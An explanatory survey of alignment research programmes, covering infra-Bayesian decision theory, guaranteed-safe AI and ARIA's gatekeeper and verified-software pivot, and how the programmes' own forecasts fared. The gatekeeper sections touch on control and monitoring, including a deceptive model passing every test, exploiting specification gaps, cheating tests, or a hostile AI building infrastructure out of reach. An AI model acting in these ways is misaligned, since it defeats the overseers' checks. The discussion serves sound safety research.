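In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a credal set instead of a single distribution. In an interview with Filan, Kosoy gave the example of an endless string of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero, with no claim about the odd ones, which could follow a rule too complex for any computer. The agent has an ordinary prior over such hypotheses and learns which of them hold. To evaluate an action, it finds the worst case under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by the prior.

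Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over everything in the set. Kosoy replied that the average is a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits. The agent must be able to calculate those predictions, so it assumes with certainty that the odd bits are simple.

Gelb shows how this assumption can cost money. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes, and chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance on either question, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But three-quarters of the time he would get at least one question wrong, and Omega can ask him that one, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Bob can avoid this loss only by adopting the strange belief that his answer affects the truth. An infra-Bayesian whose credal set allows every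 way Omega might choose the question would see that betting has a negative expected value in the worst case, and would refuse.

### Updating without changing plans

A Bayesian updates on new evidence by applying Bayes' rule to one distribution. Applying the rule to every distribution in the credal set can make an agent abandon a good plan.

Suppose a yellow ball from the same urn pays $100 automatically. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent learns this and must then bet $100 on red or black. Before the draw, planning to bet on red is equivalent to betting on red or yellow, which is worth $33.33 in the worst case. Planning to bet on black is equivalent to betting on black or yellow, which is worth $66.67, so the agent plans to bet on black.

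Then it learns that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn has b black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + b), which is at least 1/3, and the chance of black is b/(30 + b), which could be zero. The worst-case values are now $33.33 for red and $0 for black, so the agent switches to red, even though its plan already covered this case. The plan was safe because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, so a poor chance in one branch came with a good chance in the other, but the update discards the yellow branch.

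The infra-Bayesian update keeps two extra numbers with each distribution. One is a weight, equal to the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has now observed. The other is a constant, equal to the expected value of the branches that didn't happen. Here the weight is (30 + b)/90 and the constant is $100 × (60 − b)/90. The value of an action is the weight times its expected payoff, plus the constant:

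- betting on black gives $100 × b/90 + $100 × (60 − b)/90, which is $66.67 for every b;
- betting on red gives $33.33 + $100 × (60 − b)/90, which falls to $33.33 when b is 60.

The agent still bets on black. The full rule also rescales the values, which doesn't change their order.

The drawback of this consistency is that beliefs depend on goals. If a yellow ball had paid nothing, the constant would be zero, and the same agent, given the same news, would bet on red, as it would have planned. Kosoy told Filan that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done if events had gone differently. An infra-Bayesian therefore can't work out what the evidence implies before deciding what it wants, as a Bayesian can.

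The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in 1993, and Kosoy says the main novelty is the connection with reinforcement learning. An agent could also avoid updating by fixing its whole policy in advance.

### Agents that predict the agent

Credal sets also offer a way to handle Newcomb's problem. Omega puts $1 million in an opaque box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that you will also take a clear box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice can still affect, recommends taking both, and people who follow it leave with $1,000.

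Kosoy and Appel let the credal set include every prediction Omega might make, but give infinite value to any outcome in which the prediction is wrong. An agent that plans for the worst case ignores those outcomes, so it plans as if Omega will be right and takes one box. The infinite value looks like a trick, but a later version replaces it with an empty set of distributions, the formalism's way of representing an impossible outcome.

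The method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are clear, and Omega fills the second only if it predicts that you would take it alone if you saw it full. If Omega predicts that you would take both, it leaves the second box empty, so the prediction is never tested. Adding a little randomness, so that the box is sometimes full whatever Omega predicts, solves the problem because every prediction can then be tested. Kosoy calls this fix a little hacky and isn't sure it has a deeper justification.

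### What the learning theorems show

To prove that an agent learns, theorists bound its regret, which is the reward it misses by not knowing the truth from the start. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the loss per round never shrinks.

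Infra-Bayesian theorems measure regret against the best guaranteed reward under the true hypothesis, not against the best action in hindsight. If the only true hypothesis guarantees 0.4 per round and a better action happens to yield 0.8, an agent that earns 0.4 has no regret. If the agent's hypotheses also include a narrower true one that guarantees 0.7, the agent's average reward has to approach 0.7.

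Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis covers bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. In one example, an algorithm sets traffic lights in a town whose residents make a steady number of leisure trips but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The algorithm knows that the total is steady but not what it is. The regret of Kosoy's method grows like the square root of the number of rounds, N, apart from logarithmic factors. It grows only like the logarithm of N if there is a clear enough gap between the hypotheses. She also found a simple-looking family of credal sets that can be very slow to learn, with regret that can grow like N^0.9 when the options are 21-dimensional.

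In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy study a much broader class of problems, in which nature can choose any distribution in the credal set and can react to everything the agent has done. They define a quantity that measures how much reward an agent must give up to tell rival hypotheses apart. The agent can learn if good estimates are possible and this quantity shrinks fast enough as its estimates improve, but no algorithm can learn if the quantity shrinks too slowly.

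Appel and Kosoy's estimation method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible. A separate, pessimistic bettor keeps the market from overestimating reward. With 1,000 hypotheses, the market's total error stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds it runs. Appel and Kosoy credit the idea partly to the researchers who developed logical induction, so that formalism has led to at least one method that is practical in theory.

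They applied the method to two problems that Kosoy or others had already studied. For Kosoy's linear bandits, the regret bound now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square. For a small world with finitely many states, regret over T episodes grows like the square root of T, where the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). At a million episodes, those terms are 1,000 and 10,000, but other factors in the bounds can make the new bound larger than the old one for short runs. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its growth rate.

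In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) drops probabilities and studies when a learner can predict a set of possible answers. In Python code, for example, only another equals sign can follow "2=", but many symbols can follow "2==". A prediction is correct if it contains the symbol that appears and nothing that the true rule forbids. Depending on the set of hypotheses, the number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly like the square root of N, or reaches N. Square-root growth doesn't occur in the classical theory, where the learner predicts a single answer.

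These results still assume a weaker form of realizability, in which the true world need not match any hypothesis exactly but must fall inside one of the credal sets. *Ambiguous Online Learning* also assumes a finite number of possible answers, and Kosoy reports that classical methods seem not to work when no hypothesis is true even in this weaker sense. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees nothing. The theory is therefore useful only if someone can write down hypotheses about the real world that are true and narrow enough to act on.

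### The first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports the first implementation, which fourteen participants in the SPAR research program built with their mentor, Paul Rapoport. It handles only one-step decisions with a finite number of outcomes. The team stored each credal set as its corner points, which is enough because the update never creates new corner points.

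They first checked that the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian when it has no Knightian uncertainty, and it did in four simple bandit problems. They then gave it two options whose chances of giving 1 point could change every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points per round. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the first. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme case, and the team acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second option.

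For Newcomb's problem, the team put $1 in the clear box and up to $10 in the opaque one, and varied the predictor's accuracy. Taking one box is better when the accuracy is above 55%, and the agent switched to one box at that threshold. But it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn. An agent using evidential decision theory, which treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, would also take one box here.

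The most informative experiment used options with average payoffs of 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better-paying option also had a small chance of costing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which option paid more, but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The table gives results for agents that always took the option they rated highest.

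| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65.0% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent beat only the Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong. The regret figures imply that runs lasted 100 rounds, that each choice of the trapped option lost 9.6 points on average in a risky world, and that each choice to avoid it lost 0.4 points in a safe world. With those losses, a Bayesian who put the chance of a risky world above 4% would also avoid the trapped option, even knowing that it scored higher in safe worlds. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent took the worse option about 99 times out of 100.

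The team acknowledges that these tests are small. The agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the experiments don't demonstrate the kind of learning the theorems describe. Problems with several steps, continuous states or large sets of hypotheses remain open.

### From learning theory to alignment

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to prove how an AI will behave over time in an environment it doesn't know. She told Filan that anyone who wants alignment to be provable will have to deal with non-realizability at some point. The problem also comes up when an agent reasons about itself, improves itself or shares the world with other agents.

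The plan for getting from there to alignment relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which treats the agent as part of the physical world instead of as a separate thing with inputs and outputs. Kosoy thinks this matters because human values may not be expressible in terms of inputs and outputs. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she proposes Physicalist Superimitation, a protocol based on physicalism that she describes as hypothesized and that is meant to learn a user's values reliably and act on them.

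The regret theorems don't supply this last step, because Appel and Kosoy assume that the agent knows its reward function. Low regret therefore only means that the agent pursues that reward well. If the reward is wrong, a better learner does more damage. ARIA's interest in Knightian uncertainty suggests that the mathematics could be useful even without the full plan.

### Four objections

An agent that plans for the worst case may be too cautious to be useful, as it was in the safe worlds above. If every action could lead to disaster under some distribution in the credal set, the rule can't distinguish between the actions. Defenders can reply that the worst case covers only what the agent's hypotheses leave open, and that an agent with low regret must exploit any narrower hypothesis that is true. This reply works when the agent can learn the narrower hypothesis. But in the trap experiment,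 the designers had made the risk something the agent would never treat as settled. Deciding which uncertainties to treat this way is as much a judgement as choosing a prior.

Computation is a more immediate problem. The 2025 regret bounds come without an efficient algorithm, and the 2026 agent's calculations stay small because its problems are tiny. Kosoy hopes that a logic based on credal sets will be easier to compute with than classical logic, but she told Filan that she and Appel hadn't proved anything about that.

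The formalism also has little to do with neural networks. Its agents keep explicit lists of hypotheses and compare them, while a trained network has weights but no list that anyone can read. Kosoy's point that dangerous systems may use different algorithms is a reasonable defence of a long-term program, but it doesn't help a developer training a model in 2026.

Newcomers find the subject hard to enter. Kosoy's *Learning Theoretic Agenda Reading List* is a self-study course that covers technical papers on reinforcement learning and decision theory, and she still uses it with the researchers she mentors. Gelb's series and an interview by Petillo are gentler introductions. The SPAR project is the best evidence that newcomers can overcome this difficulty, because people from more than a dozen institutions learned enough to build something. It took six years from the first posts for anyone to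 do so.

### Scores on the survival traits

As of October 2026, infra-Bayesianism scores 1 for empirical contact, because the SPAR team compared its agent with calculated optimal results, but only on toy problems made for the purpose. It scores 2 for modest scope, because Kosoy and Appel have settled bounded questions about learning and expect the answers to contribute to a full alignment protocol. It scores 1 for closeness to real training, because its theorems include rewards and observed data but not weights or optimisers. It scores 2 for outside users, because neither founder is an author of the SPAR team's work and the funding came from elsewhere, although a stricter scorer might want evidence from a group with no interest in alignment. It scores 0 for an early signal of failure, because the founders have listed many open problems without saying which result would lead them to give up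 the approach.

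## Guaranteed-safe AI and its world model, specification and verifier

Infra-Bayesianism tries to design an agent that stays cautious when its models are incomplete. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on a separate checker instead. The AI can be an ordinary network that nobody understands, but people act on its output only if a simple program can verify evidence that the output meets a safety requirement. This approach has worked well for software, where engineers can state exactly what a program should do, but is much less certain to work for AI systems that act among people.

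### The three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* builds the guarantee from three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how reliably the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the car's parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. The specification could be a ranked set of rules, with avoiding collisions near the top. Without a world model, the verifier could check only how the steering depends on the camera images, not whether the car hits anyone.

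Dalrymple and his co-authors grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
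| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests that randomly vary the conditions |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
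| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Under the guaranteed-safe AI framework, a verifier counts as strong only at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example by pairing a strict model of its sensors with a loose model of the people around it.

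They also require that an AI could, at least in principle, satisfy the specification completely. Once it had, it would have no reason to push further, unlike an AI that maximises an unlimited reward.

### The gatekeeper

ARIA calls its version of this arrangement a gatekeeper. In outline, it works as follows:

1. People and AI systems write the world model and the specification, and people audit both.
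2. An AI that nobody needs to trust proposes an action, or a controller that will choose actions, and attaches a certificate.
3. A small program checks the certificate.
4. If the certificate passes, the proposal goes into use. If it fails, the AI tries again or a simpler backup controller takes over.
5. During operation, a monitor compares incoming observations with the world model and switches to the backup if they diverge.

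A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. The backup matters because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't safely be switched off.

The gatekeeper has an advantage over testing because a deceptive model can behave well on every test but can't make a false proof pass a sound checker. Such a model can still look for harmful actions that the world model or the specification fails to rule out.

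### A worked certificate

Suppose a drone hovers 3 metres from a wall, with open space on its other side. According to the world model, each second it has a 1 in 11 chance of drifting a metre towards the wall and a 10 in 11 chance of moving a metre away. The specification is that it never touches the wall.

The certificate is a formula that gives every distance a number, namely 10 to the power of minus the distance in metres. The number is 0.001 at the starting point, 0.01 at 2 metres, 0.1 at 1 metre and 1 at the wall. The checker has to confirm three things:

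- the number is never negative;
- it is at least 1 in every unsafe state;
- it never rises on average from one second to the next.

The first two are obvious from the formula. For the third, a drift towards the wall multiplies the number by 10 and a move away divides it by 10. The average after one second is therefore 10/11 + 1/11 = 1 times the current number, at every distance.

These facts limit the chance of a crash. If there were a million such drones, and any that hit the wall stayed there, their numbers would add up to 1,000 at the start, and the expected total would never rise. Each crashed drone adds 1 to the total and no drone's number is negative, so the expected number of crashes never exceeds 1,000. Each drone's chance of ever hitting the wall is therefore at most 0.1%, however long it flies.

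Nobody had to simulate a flight. Real systems have many more variables, so writing such a formula by hand is often infeasible. Ammann expects AI to help by training a neural network to serve as the formula, which a small checker would then test.

### When the world model is wrong

The 0.1% bound holds only if the world model is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, in which case the proof guarantees nothing. The chance of a crash could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the original bound. Even a proof of a 0.01% bound would lower the total only to about 1.01%.

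The risk is worse if the model can fail at any moment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that if the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per step, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 100 steps. This is a reason to verify a system for a short period, then require a new certificate before it continues.

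Another remedy is to use a model with weaker assumptions. Suppose wind could raise the chance of drifting towards the wall to anything up to 1 in 5, and nobody can say how likely each value is. The first formula now fails, because at 1 in 5 its value roughly doubles each second on average. But 4 to the power of minus the distance passes for every chance in the range. It starts at 1/64, so the chance of a crash is at most 1.6%. This guarantee is weaker, but it holds for a wider range of wind conditions.

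Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest that the world model list a range of things each person might do, because an accurate model of a person would be too complicated to audit. The verifier would have to approve the AI's behaviour for everything in that range. The wider the range, the fewer useful actions would pass.

### ARIA's original plan

Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA's £59 million programme divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute an objection. The first would show that people can specify safety in the real world, by building a modelling tool for experts who aren't mathematicians. The second would show that provably safe AI can compete, by training a controller that did better in simulation than uncertified ones. The third would show that somebody would use such a system, by getting an organisation to run one in production. Possible applications included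 balancing electricity grids and planning clinical trials.

Dalrymple used a simplified game-theoretic model to argue that these demonstrations could lead to worldwide agreement on gatekeepers. In the model, countries and companies have reason to cooperate if the necessary research takes less than 15 years and the restricted systems offer more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He also thought any one of the three demonstrations would be valuable by itself.

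### The pivot

The £18 million that ARIA had moved into general tools by November 2025 was originally meant for the second area, in which a single non-profit was to adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that were easy to verify. ARIA offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared bids. But Dalrymple came to expect that he would choose none of them, because ordinary models would probably gain many of these abilities anyway. ARIA reports that when he mentioned this to its chief technology officer, the officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and they then stopped.

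ARIA gave another reason for cancelling the next round of physical applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than the general-purpose chat interface, but it now says that progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Because agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely, Ammann proposes in her May 2026 thesis to make society harder to attack instead. She wants fleets of AI agents to write software along with proofs that it is secure, and leaves physical systems for later. ARIA has chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and include work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

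The change made partial success more useful by narrowing the programme's scope. Under the original plan, a certified grid controller might have worked perfectly and still not persuaded anyone to restrict frontier AI. Dalrymple's leading idea after the pivot was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power and water systems, which would be useful whatever AI companies decided. But a firewall protects against a dangerous AI without making the AI itself safer, so the programme has also moved away from alignment.

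The new plan should also give the programme evidence sooner because, as Dalrymple pointed out, software gives quicker feedback than a power grid. Under ARIA's current call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate red team attacks each verified system. A successful attack would be hard to explain away. The earlier applications work was much further from a test. One team, for example, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

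### What verified software has achieved

The case for the narrower plan rests on work that people did largely by hand. Its foundation is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls everything else). Its designers proved that its code does what its specification requires. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing it took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven, not counting nine spent improving the tools. The operation that matters most for its speed took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel.

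HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether such proofs would stop attackers. At the start, a professional red team had six weeks with a set of vehicles and their source code. It found serious weaknesses in all of them and could take control of a quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. After 16 months, the red team spent another six weeks trying to break in remotely and failed.

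The next test included a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two people. Its builders could not replace all its software, so they used seL4 to isolate the critical parts from an ordinary, unverified Linux system. The red team had full administrator access to that system, but after six weeks it had neither escaped nor disturbed the flight controls. In one test, the team attacked a flying quadcopter from inside and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

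Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA, so she has a stake in this account. But the results depended on attackers whose job was to break in. HACMS assumed correct hardware and excluded attackers with physical access, and its proofs couldn't stop someone from jamming the radio.

CompCert is another project that shows where verified software tends to fail. It is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, and its author proved that its translations are correct. Researchers who tested C compilers on random programs reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no wrong translations from the verified part.

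### AI-written proofs

In four of the projects that Fisher and colleagues list, each line of code needed between about 9 and 100 lines of proof. ARIA is betting that AI can remove most of this effort. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Proving that much code correct at seL4's rate would take nearly 18 person-years. The comparison is pessimistic because seL4 needed more effort than most projects, but it explains why writing code has outpaced checking it.

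AI can already produce some machine-checked proofs, such as Lorell's proof about natural latents. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by an advocate of the approach, describes an automated method that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that also adds numbers. The researchers then proved the program correct for all numbers, not only those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example.

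Proof checking also makes a good training signal, because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a model can learn to pass a set of software tests by cheating. Dalrymple therefore hopes AI companies will train on ARIA's tools, which would make their models better at using them.

But a checked proof can be of little use if it proves the wrong thing. Lorell's first bound was correct but too loose to be useful. Similarly, an AI could write a firewall that satisfies a specification with an important rule missing. The eight ARIA projects are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The most informative results will be how much code the teams verify and how often the red team still breaks in.

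### Models of people and biology

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the most serious threats involve things nobody can model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The amount of data would also be a problem, since one research team needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

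A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the real one, which was for DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains both ideas. It lists those synthesisers among the easy early targets, but it also describes an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against the second idea but weak against the first, which needs a list of pathogens instead of a model of the body, though the list would miss any pathogen an AI had just invented.

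Dalrymple and his co-authors anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. People might also be unable to audit the AI's model. The co-authors also argue that every safety method makes assumptions about the world and that theirs at least requires writing them down. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true.

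### Harms that nobody specified

A reader of Dickson's post gave an example that involves only software. Engineers can prove that a program has no memory errors, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way the program could harm any other system. The engineers could forbid the program to affect anything, but then it would be useless.

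Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, appears to have answered in the same discussion that his aim is narrower. He wants to protect infrastructure by designing it to be verifiable from the start, and then to use verified hardware to limit what AI systems can do. This avoids having to specify all possible harm. Another reader objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of reach, and Omohundro agreed that this was a serious problem.

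A specification can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Dalrymple and his co-authors concede that a stand-in for "harm" may work in normal conditions and break down when a capable AI optimises against it. They argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. But other approaches rarely claim a guarantee, so an error in the specification is more misleading in this one.

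### Proofs about code and claims about the world

Dickson's clearest example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check that its software had no internal flaws. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the code would not reduce the rest.

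He also asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A buyer would have to inspect the circuits for defects and hidden changes, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't do that. Ammann accepts that this is an unsolved problem. In her thesis, she argues that a proof achieves little unless other parties will rely on it, and asks how outsiders could confirm that it belongs to the right system.

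Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some of the limits are theoretical, because even simplified forms of checking the meaning of an AI's output are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, although many individual cases may be easy. The basic task behind much automated verification, finding values that make a logical formula true, is also NP-complete. Yet the best program of 2011 solved 80 test problems in about 40 seconds, while the best program of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds on the same computer. Engineers can avoid the hard cases by designing systems to be easy to verify.

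These objections mostly don't apply to the narrower plan. Engineers can write down what a firewall should do, and a red team can attack the finished machine as well as the code. But the plan still depends on alignment. Ammann says that the amount of help AI can give depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and that ARIA is watching whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The checker protects against false proofs but not against bad specifications, which AI systems will also help write.

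### Scores on the survival traits

As of October 2026, the original program scores 0 for empirical contact, because ARIA changed course before its main test of a certified controller against uncertified ones. The narrowed program scores 2, because HACMS compared what its proofs predicted with real attacks on a helicopter that others had built. People wrote most of those proofs, though, so a scorer who wanted a test of AI-written proofs would keep it at 0. For modest scope, the original scores 1, because it posed bounded questions without settling them, and the narrowed program scores 2, because seL4 settled one and ARIA expects many such results together to make society more resilient. For closeness to real training, the original scores 1, because its formalism included the weights of neural controllers, and the narrowed program scores 0, because a verified firewall involves no weights, loss,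 data or optimiser. Both score 1 for outside users, because ARIA pays the teams that use its tools, and the people who adopted seL4 earlier were not using it to make AI safe. Both score 2 for an early signal of failure, because the original was due to beat existing operations in at least one field by the programme's end, and a red team tests the narrowed program on a fixed schedule.

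## What the programs predicted about their own progress

ARIA changed its plan before the main test was due, so some of its original forecasts will never be checked. Leaders of other programs also predicted how far they would get and by when, and several of those dates have passed. The record is small and comes mostly from two programs. But the forecasters knew their projects better than anyone, so their errors help show how well people can predict which programs will succeed.

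To score a forecast, you need an event that anyone can check and a date by which it should have happened. A probability helps too, but you can't tell from one forecast whether the probability was right. If someone gives an event a 40% chance and it doesn't happen, 40% may still have been the right estimate.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

John Wentworth published a plan for solving alignment in 2021 and has updated it around the end of every year since, starting with *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022). Timaeus set itself targets in February 2024 and added more in early 2025.

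| Forecast | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, 2021: efficient algorithms for extracting natural abstractions, ready to demonstrate | First half of 2022 | Missed |
| Wentworth, private estimate from 2021: about three years to settle the core concepts | About the end of 2024 | Missed |
| Wentworth, 2022: 40% chance that the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of networks | End of 2024 | Did not happen |
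| Timaeus, 2024: some idea of whether automated circuit discovery is feasible | Mid-2024 | No verdict in its early 2025 report |
| Timaeus, 2024: analyse GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 | End of 2024 | Reached larger models, but listed no study of GPT-2 |
| Timaeus, 2025: apply its techniques to models with tens of billions of weights | End of 2025 | The main result of 2026 took its measurements on a model with 9 billion |
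| Timaeus, 2025: concrete safety improvements for current frontier models | Early 2026 | Missed |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Wentworth expected work on theory and applications to overlap, so the three years for theory need not have ended in 2024. A year later, though, he described natural latents as only the first core piece of the theory. Timaeus may have used its tools on bigger models without publishing the results.

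Timaeus had also planned to finish two projects with the UK AI Security Institute by April 2025. One would test whether a model passes an evaluation by memorising or by generalising, and the other would study how far thieves could compress a stolen model. A paper on compression appeared, but that doesn't show whether the project finished on time.

### How Wentworth's dates moved

In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan a better than 50% chance of working in time. His median estimate was that AGI, meaning AI with general human-level ability, would arrive in 10–15 years. He also expected alignment to become a field with a shared roadmap and tools within about five years.

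A year later, he revealed that he had privately estimated eight years for the whole plan, three for theory and five for making the theory work in practice. He judged that progress was on schedule or slightly ahead, and cut the estimate to seven. But the one result he had set a date for, a demonstration of working algorithms, "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A more limited calculation on an image-generating network had gone well. He had also spent much of the year at conferences and training new researchers.

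He noted that theory had moved faster than expected and practice slower, which could mean that the theory was losing touch with reality, but he considered the difference too small to worry about.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) sets out goals but gives no dates for them. The largest goal is to prove a "grand theorem" that structures inside trained systems tend to match natural abstractions in their surroundings. Researchers could then use the theorem to build an instrument that measures which things in an environment are natural concepts.

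In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that worked by changing natural latents inside a network. The editor didn't work well, and they later called the project a pretty major mistake because even its failure taught them little. During 2024 they estimated that they would need to be three or four times as productive to be on track. By the end of that year Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its questions and methods, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

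*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives no odds or date and calls the search for the next core piece "wide open". One reader complained that progress didn't match Wentworth's earlier statements about how close he was.

Wentworth's five-year forecast runs to the end of 2026. He has already abandoned the part about the field as a whole. He also said he at least expected to have a workable paradigm of his own, which looks unlikely to happen in the next few months.

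### The doubts Timaeus resolved

Timaeus began from the premise that structure in neural networks forms in phase transitions, and *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed studying networks through those transitions. Seven months later, Timaeus wrote that its two main uncertainties had been whether anyone could estimate the quantities of singular learning theory at a useful scale and confirm the theory's predictions on realistic models, and whether structure really forms in phase transitions.

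The first doubt has been better resolved. In February 2024 Timaeus could report accurate estimates only for deep linear networks, but it thought there was a good chance of reaching much larger, nonlinear models. Its move to models with billions of parameters a year later is the clearest success among the forecasts, though the UCLA study raised doubts about the standard sampler.

Timaeus resolved the second doubt partly by changing the question. The transitions it found fit the theory's definition but were not always fast when measured in training steps, so it began to call them "developmental stages". It also predicted only that enough important structure would form this way, not that all structure would. Timaeus reported this change openly, and finding stages that were not visible in the loss was a real result. But the weaker claim is harder to refute, because nobody has said how much structure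 is enough.

In early 2025 Timaeus acknowledged a third doubt, whether its scientific understanding would make AI safer. It aimed to show concrete improvements on frontier models within 6–12 months. The closest result is the reward model that Murfet's group retrained at Resolution. It didn't exist until June 2026, after the deadline, and it was a small open model rather than a frontier one. The work still did roughly what Timaeus had hoped for, so the forecast was wrong mainly about the date and the type of model.

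### ARIA's assumptions

ARIA's forecasts in early 2024 were mostly assumptions about the outside world. It expected to need a dedicated team to adapt AI models, thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and hoped for international agreement on gatekeepers. It has since given up the first two assumptions and lowered its hopes for the third.

In November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations.

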